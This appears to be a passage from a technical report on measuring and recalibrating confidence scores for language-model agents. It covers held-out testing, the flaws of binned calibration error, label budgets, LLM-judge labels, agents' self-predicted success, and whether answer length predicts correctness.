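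The Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.24 come from maps fitted and scored on the same ten answers, so they shouldn't be expected to hold for new ones. If scorer B gives an eleventh answer 0.95, the map converts that to 1.0. If the answer is wrong, it gets the maximum penalty, and B's average doubles to 0.16. Such an error wouldn't be very surprising, because an agent that is right 60% of the time gets five out of five by luck about 8% of the time.

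A recalibration map meant for real use therefore needs to be tested on held-out answers, which played no part in the fitting. When labels are scarce, a developer can split the answers into five parts, fit on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every answer has a score from a map fitted without its label. Khan and Misri did this and compared the results with fitting and scoring on the same items. Isotonic regression and histogram binning both had an error of 0.000 on the items used for fitting. On held-out items their errors were 0.108 and 0.059 respectively, against 0.143 with no recalibration. Platt scaling had an error of 0.035 on the items used for fitting and 0.078 on held-out items. Averaging over ten different splits changed the order of the methods and put Platt scaling first, with an error of 0.046, so a single split is not a good basis for choosing between them.

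### Where the measures mislead

ECE depends on the bins. In the example, ten bins of equal width separate B's scores of 0.95 and 0.85. Five bins group them, with an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, and B's ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.30 though no score has changed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error, and constructs cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the ImageNet image collection, the 15 bins then in common use gave an error of around 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

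Stated confidence makes the problem worse in one respect, because models favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of GPT-5.2's confidence reports on a multiple-choice exam were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers to a different bin at once. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method, whatever bins it uses, can estimate ECE reliably for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. If a score can take any value around 0.5, then for some pattern the expected estimate of a squared version of ECE will be off by at least 0.125, however many labels are collected.

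They offer a substitute that needs no bins. They sort the answers by score, calculate label minus score for each answer, multiply the differences for each pair of neighbours, then add up the products and divide by the number of answers. If the score is calibrated, the differences average zero at every score, and so do the products. If answers scored around 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the differences there average −0.3 and the products about 0.09. On average, this measure never overstates the squared error, and it greatly understates it only when miscalibration varies sharply between nearly equal scores.

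Other papers still use bins but set them by a rule rather than by hand. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers in each bin and bases the number of bins on the sample size, with eleven bins for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

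In practice, the objection matters less than the proofs suggest. Khan and Misri recomputed their calibration errors under five binning rules. The error before recalibration ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but the three versions they compared always ranked in the same order. Many composite scores avoid the issue because they take only a few values. The fallback formula in noos, for example, can produce only three. A developer can group answers by score and count how many in each group were right, without choosing bins.

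Small samples have the opposite effect and make a good score look bad. Even with perfect calibration, five answers scored 0.85 can't be right 85% of the time, because four correct answers make 80% and five make 100%. Khan and Misri simulated how large the ECE of a perfectly calibrated score could get by chance. One simulation in twenty exceeded 0.052 with 681 items and 0.195 with 25 items. A group of 25 items in their data had an ECE of 0.154, which is within the range chance produces, so an ECE means little without the number of answers behind it.

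A constant score equal to the base rate has an ECE of zero. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), ECE can be deceptively low for the same reason when accuracy is high and every answer gets a high score. The remedy is to report AUROC alongside ECE, because a constant score always has an AUROC of 0.50.

Pooling different kinds of question can also hide calibration errors. Laya's ECE across all 1,065 items was 0.073, which looks acceptable, but its average confidence was 0.22 above its accuracy on questions with twelve options and 0.05 below on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled. When Khan and Misri applied one correction to all items, the pooled ECE rose to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. An agent that both looks up dates and drafts contracts could easily have the same problem.

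The other measures also have limitations. AUROC doesn't show where to set a cut-off. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, so A and B score nearly the same. Risk–coverage curves assign no penalty to a withheld answer, and Lin and colleagues point out that this ignores the harm done when an agent stops halfway through a task, since some of its actions may be irreversible.

### How many labelled answers a check needs

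The smallest useful check tests a single cut-off. A company that sends out every answer scored 0.90 or higher wants to know how many of those are wrong. If about 85% to 90% are right, the company needs between 140 and 200 labelled answers from above the cut-off to estimate the share to within five percentage points, and roughly 400 to 550 to estimate it to within three.

Checking the whole scale takes more, and medical statisticians have worked out how much. Their models predict, say, a patient's chance of getting worse, and a probability paired with a yes-or-no outcome is the same kind of data as a confidence score paired with a label. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model for hospital patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated, and drew its calibration curve again and again from fresh samples.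 With 100 patients, those given a 90% risk appeared to have a risk of anywhere from about 60% to 100%. Larger samples narrowed the spread:

| Patients in the sample | Typical spread between curves |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

They settled on 949 as a sensible sample size for that model and thought increasing it to 2,137 was hard to justify. They prefer this kind of calculation to rules of thumb, but the rules are useful for a first estimate. The rules count cases of each outcome, so the rarer outcome determines how large the sample must be. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients who had the event being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models*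 cites a preference for more than 250 with the event and 250 without.

Most agents are wrong less often than they are right, and the more accurate an agent is, the more answers have to be checked to find a given number of wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time gives 100 wrong answers in about 330 answers and 200 in about 670. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, those totals rise to about 1,000 and 2,000.

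A reasonable estimate is about 200 labelled answers to check a single cut-off and 500 to 1,000 to check the whole scale, for each kind of task. Where tests or reference answers supply the labels, the check takes an afternoon of computing, plus the cost of the runs. At the pace of *GDPval*, 200 labels would take more than 200 hours of expert time. Many small teams won't pay for that, so the objection that labels cost too much is serious for them.

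Fitting a correction takes fewer labels than proving that it works. Khan and Misri counted how many labelled items per group each method needed to remove at least 35% of the original error. Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Kumar and colleagues explain why in theory. Histogram binning needs more labels as the number of different probabilities it can output grows, while a two-parameter curve, such as the one Platt scaling fits, uses all the labels at once. A team with only fifty labels should probably fit a two-parameter curve, treat the result as provisional and keep collecting labels.

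*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a strong but overconfident model without labels, by comparing it with a weaker model that is better calibrated. Suppose the strong model gives half of all cases a 10% chance and the other half 70%, which implies an overall rate of 40%. If a calibrated reference puts the rate at 50%, the two can't both be calibrated, and the method changes the strong model's probabilities by the smallest amount that removes the contradiction. It cut ECE by over 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks, using models of 8 billion parameters. But someone has to know that the reference is well calibrated, and checking that usually requires labels.

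### When the labels come from a judge

Labels from a language-model judge are cheaper, but critics object that the judge makes mistakes, so the test only compares one model's output with another's. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates, the share q₁ of right answers that it marks right and the share q₀ of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge marks as right a share of

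(q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀)

In their example, a judge correctly identifies 90% of right answers (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7). It would mark 90% of scorer B's top group as right when all of them are, and 42% of the bottom group when only 20% are. These errors narrow the measured gap between the groups, so a score that separates right answers from wrong ones looks less useful than it is. A perfectly calibrated group scored 0.85 would show an accuracy of 0.81.

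If the two rates are known, solving the formula for θ corrects the distortion. People estimate these rates by labelling a sample that the judge has also labelled, and the judge can then label thousands of answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels gave an interval less than 0.1 wide for the true accuracy, assuming a very large number of judged answers.

The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates whatever the score. This assumption can fail, which matters a great deal for composite scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that labelling errors unrelated to the confidence score at worst pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5 without favouring any of them. Errors that share a bias with the score systematically help some methods and hurt others. If a labelling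 method is more likely to mark answers of a certain length correct and the confidence formula counts words, the formula's test result will partly measure that shared bias. Length alone looked competitive as a confidence score when the team labelled answers by their word overlap with a reference, but it came last when language models judged the answers.

The same team had people label 450 answers, and of the seven labelling methods tested, language-model judges agreed best with the human labels. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 outputs that found only one mismatch between judge and human, on questions that allowed a strict comparison with a reference answer. The objection to judges is weak for such questions. It is stronger for long reports with no reference answer, and stronger still when the same model supplies both the confidence score and the judgment, since both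 may then reflect the same mistakes.

### Calibration on a new task

A calibration map fitted to one kind of task may fail on another. This is probably the most serious objection, because the failure can't be detected from the score itself. *RoboJev* (2026) tested a model that judges from images whether a robot has succeeded. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot but 0.148 on unseen types, mostly because it scored successes too low.

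Calibration depends more on the task than on some other factors, such as language. *Zuse* (2026) examined a model that answers multiple-choice questions in European languages. On the same items, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across languages by little more than chance would produce. Across sources of questions, confidence ranged from 0.071 below accuracy to 0.091 above it. A single correction fitted on development data reduced the error on 7 of the 11 sources, but left it unchanged or made it worse on the other four.

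Khan and Misri's careful procedure also looks weaker when it is tested on a set left out of the fitting. Their original held-out items came from the same seven sets as the items used for fitting, and recalibration cut the error on them from 0.143 to 0.073. When they fitted on six sets and scored the seventh, the error fell only to 0.099, and recalibration made calibration worse on two of the seven sets. They repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the model. Recalibration helped 31 of them when the sets were mixed and 21 when one was held out.

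Confidence cut-offs also transfer poorly between datasets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took a cut-off fitted on one multiple-choice exam and applied it to another. The system answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the cut-off was fitted on the second exam. When the same test was run between two sets of open questions, the system answered none. The paper attributes this to the change of dataset, but the system also answered none with cut-offs fitted on labels from the second set, so the change can't be the whole explanation.

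Defenders of testing recommend collecting labels where the agent works. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) recommends a held-out set from the deployment itself. A developer who adds a tool or allows longer runs needs a new set, since calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over many steps. A score checked on last year's invoices may be wrong about this year's contracts, but that is no reason to trust a formula that hasn't been tested on either.

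Labels collected in deployment usually cover only answers that score below the cut-off, because people review those and the rest are sent out unchecked. The company therefore learns a great deal about answers scored 0.60 but nothing about those scored 0.95, which it has promised are safe. To test that promise, it also has to send reviewers a random sample of the high-scoring answers.

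## The case for asking the agent itself

By the end of a task, an agent's context holds the question, every page it opened, the searches that found nothing, the error messages and its own reasoning. Supporters of stated confidence argue that a score based on all of this should be more informative than one computed from the finished answer alone.

Suppose in the plant example the 1988 annual report gives 1987 as the opening year and the company history gives 1989. An agent might answer 1987 and attach both files. A formula that counts references would raise the confidence score for the second file, even though that file contradicts the answer. The agent has processed both files and could output a confidence of 0.60 instead of 0.85.

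Asking the agent also takes little extra compute and works with any model. Sampling several answers at every step and comparing them, by contrast, multiplies the compute needed for a long run, as Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

An agent's confidence score may not reflect the information it has in context. Researchers have tested whether it does on single questions since 2022 and more recently on whole tasks.

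### From single answers to whole tasks

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They called the predicted quantity P(IK), for "probability that I know". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, had a model write its confidence as part of its text. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied ways to get calibrated confidence scores from models tuned with human feedback. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared ways to ask models for their confidence when researchers cannot access the models' internals.

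That work mostly concerned single answers. An agent that repairs software has to predict the result of dozens of steps, some of which it hasn't taken yet. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this prediction P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". Researchers have also begun to train models to make it, using the outcomes of whole tasks.

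### What coding agents predicted

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100, and software tests determined which attempts were correct.

A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, it saw the steps taken so far. After the work, it saw the finished patch and the changed code. In a final variant, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

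| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

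Every average estimate in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given better (lower) Brier scores than any way of asking the agent. This constant forecast would have scored about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best scores from asking were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

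The rankings were weak, and 100 tasks are too few to measure them well. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had the patch by then. None of the differences is significant, and all three models would do better before the work by chance about one time in eight.

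Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from how hard the task is. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the main risk cited was finding the exact name of an internal setting. After the work, the estimate rose to 82% because the patch looked sound, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the work tended to fall as the run went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so a falling estimate was not a useful warning that a run was going wrong. GPT's declines had no significant relation to the outcome.

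Looking for bugs first lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary review put the patch's chance of success at 85%. The search for bugs revealed that a later function would drop the field from the output, so the estimate fell to 25%, and the patch did fail.

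GPT's estimates fell by 0.11 on solved tasks and by 0.12 on failed ones, so its improvement was not the kind a supporter of self-assessment would hope for. A nearly uniform drop reduces overconfidence without improving the ranking, and Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates corrected the overconfidence much better, with an ECE of 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues mention no held-out tasks for that figure, so it is probably too optimistic. Such a low ECE is also easy to achieve, because a recalibrated score with an AUROC of 0.58 would give most tasks a value near 35%.

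For the other two models, the search for bugs may have added information, because their estimates fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones. Claude's fell by 0.16 on failed tasks and 0.08 on solved ones, and Gemini's by 0.18 and 0.05, but chance could explain the difference for either model.

Defenders of stated confidence can fairly object that the estimates made after the work came from a fresh agent that saw the patch but not the steps that produced it. The argument for asking the agent itself rests on its knowledge of those steps, such as a test that failed twice before it passed. The estimates made during the work did draw on those steps, but their AUROCs ranged only from 0.49 to 0.64.

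*Last Step Matters* (2026) had the working agent report its confidence with every tool call on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, while 31% of the runs succeeded, and ECE was 0.46. By the last step, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. The extra evidence brought confidence closer to the success rate, but they still differed by more than 30 points.

### Predicting success and recognizing it

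Newer models have replaced all three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and stronger models may judge their own work better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small 9-billion-parameter models. Each model read a description of a command-line task and estimated its chance of success before starting. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 points too high, compared with 22 and 38 points for the small models. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

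On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. GLM-5.2's better calibration therefore comes partly from its higher success rate, since a model that predicts success on nearly every task is less wrong if it usually succeeds.

The same study found better results for judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, had each model score the records one at a time, and checked whether the attempt with the highest score had passed. On the easier set, a random choice would pass 42.0% of the time and a perfect judge's choice would pass 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, scoring its own attempts, reached 54.2%, and GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%. On the harder set, a random choice would pass 21.6% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B reached 35.8% and GLM-5.2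 reached 44.0%.

These comparisons are between attempts at the same task, so a model can't do well just by spotting easy tasks. The record of an agent's work contains evidence about whether it succeeded, and a model can use some of that evidence. The scores can still be useless as probabilities. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had passed.

### Stated confidence as a ranking

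Matsnev tested five models on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and simulated versions of real websites (REAL). Each combination of model, prompt and benchmark was tested on 100 tasks, and the agent gave a confidence score at every step. Matsnev concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they can be used as probabilities.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported. GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompts and five sets of tasks, and it was overconfident in every case. The support for ranking is more uneven. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's last stated confidence had a good AUROC on WebShop (0.86) and ALFWorld (0.85), but on REAL it was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. A second prompt, which kept earlier confidence statements in the agent's context, raised the REAL figure to 0.71.

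Some of the highest AUROCs in the study have little to do with confidence. Scoring a whole run by multiplying the confidences from all its steps gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld. Matsnev replaced the model's confidences with random numbers and still got 0.92 to 0.94. Scoring each run as one divided by its number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs on ALFWorld were longer, so the product mostly measured length, and its high AUROC is weak evidence that the model can judge its own success.

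An agent can also report what kind of doubt it has, which a formula over the answer can't easily do. If someone asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, the agent may be sure how to use the shop but unsure which shirt to buy. A single number mixes the two. Matsnev had the agent give a separate number for how incomplete the request was, and required it to ask the user for details when that number reached 0.5. In tests of this method, half the requests had details deliberately left out.

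The study scores the agent's decisions to ask with F1, which combines the share of its questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that it identified. The separate number raised average F1 by 73% on ALFWorld over the simplest prompt. But an agent that always asked for details would score about 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete. The new method averaged 0.68 on ALFWorld, barely better than constant asking, and 0.46 on WebShop, which is worse. F1 doesn't measure how much constant asking would annoy users.

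The extra questions in the prompt may also lower task success. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the most elaborate one, though a drop that small could be chance. For GPT-5.1 on REAL, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev looked at runs that failed only with the longer prompt and found that the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

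### Training an agent to predict its outcome

All these studies prompted models that had not been trained specifically to predict whether a task would succeed, so poor estimates may reflect a lack of training rather than a limit of the method. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state at every step a confidence that matched the eventual outcome.

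Write c for the confidence stated at one step and Y for the outcome of the whole run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The central part of the reward for that step is

1 − (c − Y)²

This is one minus the Brier penalty, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability of success. If 30% of runs succeed from a given point, a stated 0.90 gets 0.99 when the run succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, which averages 0.43. A stated 0.30 averages 0.79. Other terms reward the model for writing the number in the right format and, in some versions, for avoiding the ends of the scale.

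The first experiment trained the model on recorded runs, one for each game or shopping task, and rewarded it for reproducing the recorded action as well as for its confidence. Hathidara measured how well the model's stated confidence separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones, using recordings held out of training. A control predicted success from only the step number and the length of the model's output.

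| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence with the effect of both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training turned the agent's confidence score from a close to useless predictor into a fair one in all three environments, including TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

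Those gains are less impressive because the control did better than the trained model on ALFWorld and TextWorld, using two features that a program can count without reading the text. These features work because each step is labeled with the outcome of its run, and failed runs tend to be longer, so late steps come mostly from failures. Counting steps would have been more accurate there and taken less compute. This doesn't show that hand-built formulas work, because the control's weights were fitted to known outcomes.

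The trained model's confidence reflected more than the step number, though. With the effects of step number and length removed, its AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's fell to between 0.48 and 0.53. The clearest success was on WebShop, although the interval there is wide, from 0.77 to 0.91.

In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live runs on ALFWorld. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average stated confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Over the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help predict success, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The share of tasks solved hardly changed.

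Hathidara then separated two possible reasons for a good ranking. An agent may have learned which tasks are hard for it, or it may be able to tell that the current attempt is going badly. On ALFWorld, the gain came from learning which tasks are hard. None of the four versions was significantly better than the untrained model at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. On TextWorld, early confidence became better at separating such attempts, but a control run couldn't show whether the confidence reward or the practice in formatting was responsible.

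Knowing which tasks are hard may be enough for a review queue. It doesn't help a program pick the best of several attempts at one task, because the difficulty is the same for all of them.

Training also makes the model's stated confidence a fitted score, although the model still writes it out itself. The recorded runs included 200 outcomes each for ALFWorld and TextWorld and 372 for WebShop, and the model learned a separate set of adjustments for each environment. The trained score may be better than a weighted sum, since the model can draw on everything in its context, but it loses the advantage of needing no labels. Hathidara didn't show that a model trained in one of these environments is calibrated in another.

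*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training that mainly rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The paper calls this faithful calibration and distinguishes it from agreement with accuracy, which has a smaller role in the reward. A model that answers 1978 in nine tries out of ten would be faithful if it stated 0.90, even if the plant opened in 1987. That number accurately describes the model's own hesitation, which is what many people mean by confidence, but someone deciding whether to skip a review needs to know how often the answers are right.

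### How often the newest models guess

The most recent models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

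Other leading models guess far more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrong, and its guessing rate was roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but an answer from Carbon was more likely to be correct.

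Rates can also change quickly between models from one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results came from an older version of the test and aren't comparable with the newer ones. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the current version. That rank is little help in judging how often the model guesses, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal.

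These tests measure how often a model guesses, not the confidence it states. A model that answered every question would have a guessing rate of 100%, but it could still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0.10 to each answer it was unsure of. A model that rarely guessed could also be overconfident, for example by attaching 0.99 to every answer it gave. The Gemini models' low rates do show that a current model can often decline to answer when it doesn't know, which is some reason to expect a useful confidence score from it. However, the questions test factual recall, and an agent's failures often come from steps that went wrong during the task.

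### What would show that asking is enough

To test stated confidence at its best, researchers would wait until the end of a run and ask the agent that did the work how confident it is, with all its steps still in context. They would need current models and more than 100 tasks with reliable labels. Kaddour and colleagues report intervals that extend about 0.12 on either side of the AUROC, and halving that would take around 400 tasks.

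The agent's stated confidence would then have to rank answers better than the number of steps and output length do. If it didn't, a developer with correctness labels would do better to fit a score to those two counts. Running the agent several times on each task would show whether it can judge an individual attempt or only the difficulty of the task. This matters to anyone who uses confidence to choose between attempts.

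A fixed cut-off would also require the agent's stated confidence to stay calibrated across kinds of task. Otherwise, asking the agent would take as many rounds of labelling as fitting a score does.

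## Do length and shared keywords go with correct answers?

Length and shared keywords are the easiest features to measure, and together they account for half of the total weight in the constructed formula S. Giving either one a positive weight assumes that longer answers, or answers with more of the expected words, are correct more often.

### Two readings of a long answer

Designers who score longer answers higher usually treat length as a sign of thoroughness. An agent that has read five documents has more to report than one that stopped after the first, and a three-word reply may be a refusal or truncated output. A very short market report has probably left something out.

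But a long answer can also come from a model that lacks the information. A model that can recall when the plant opened can give just the year, while one that can't may describe the company's history, mention several dates and add qualifications. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, suggests that wrong answers also run long because a model that has written something false adds detail to keep the text coherent, and because one early error leads to others.

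Longer answers may be wrong more often because hard questions tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong. Suppose an agent answers 100 easy questions in 20 words each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions in 120 words each and gets 40 right. Within each group every answer has the same length, so length can't separate right from wrong. But across all 200 answers, a score that favours short answers has an AUROC of 0.77. That score would help to order a review queue but not to choose between two answers to the same question, and telling the agent to write less wouldn't make it more accurate.

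### Short answers to factual questions

*The Illusion of Progress* tested length on about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered the questions with prompts that asked for concise answers. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a reference answer, and refusals counted as wrong.

The study compared length with established signals of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, a program has the model answer the same question several times (ten here), groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Perplexity, another of these signals, is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

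| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Longer answers were more often wrong, so a confidence score that rose with the length of a single answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.33 for Llama and 0.31 for Mistral, clearly worse than the 0.5 of random guessing. The noos rule, which lowers the score of replies under 40 characters, would have the same problem on questions like these, where a right answer is often just a name or a date.

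According to the paper, simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors such as semantic entropy. The results support "rival" but mostly not "exceed", since the average length of ten answers beat semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and question set and tied in another. Semantic entropy uses the same ten answers, so measuring average length instead saves little computation. A formula applied to a single answer can use only one of the three length measures, which was the weakest for Llama and the second best for Mistral.

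The effect may come partly from refusals rather than false claims, because a sentence explaining that the model can't answer is longer than a name or a date. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, included answer length as a baseline and knew of no earlier work that had used it to estimate uncertainty. They ranked 14 methods across several models and question sets, using a panel of language-model judges for the labels, and counted how often each method finished in the top three:

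| Method | Share of top-three finishes |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% |
| Answer length | 31% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 25% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% |

An average method out of 14 would finish in the top three about 21% of the time, so length did better than average. The ranking doesn't show how well any method separates right answers from wrong ones.

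Another test by Ielanskyi and colleagues comes closer to explaining the length effect. They shuffled some of the words in the passages that questions were about and checked which signals rose with the amount of shuffling. Answer length tracked it very well. The questions hadn't changed, so differences in their difficulty don't explain the result. The models seem to have written more when they had less usable information, though the paper leaves the cause open.

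Length can rank last among confidence signals and still carry information about correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer ranked last of all the signals listed for Llama, but its AUROC was 0.671, above the 0.5 expected by chance. Length also ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' comparison when language models judged the answers, which seems to count against it, but the ranking alone doesn't show that length is uninformative.

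### Longer answers written from evidence

The length effect can disappear when answers are paragraphs long, as agents' answers often are. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, ranging from very small open models to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question once on its own and once with a report of relevant evidence, which a separate program had compiled from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. The researchers call the second condition agentic, although the tested models did no searching themselves.

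The study measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. It compared the lengths of right and wrong answers using Cliff's δ. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, δ is the share in which the right answer is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. Adding 1 to δ and dividing by 2 gives the AUROC of a score that increases with length.

| | Median length, right answers | Median length, wrong answers | Cliff's δ | AUROC of rewarding length |
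|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 280 tokens | 256 tokens | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Model with evidence report | 660 tokens | 668 tokens | −0.004 | 0.50 |

For models working alone, the difference is statistically significant only because there were 5,746 answers, and an AUROC of 0.52 is too low to be useful in practice.

The results with the evidence report also show that combining question sets can reverse a comparison. Right answers were slightly longer than wrong ones in both sets, at 702 tokens against 689 in one and 596 against 593 in the other. When the sets were combined, right answers were slightly shorter, because the set with longer answers also had a higher share of wrong ones (23% compared with 12%). These differences are small enough to be chance, but combining sets could reverse large differences too.

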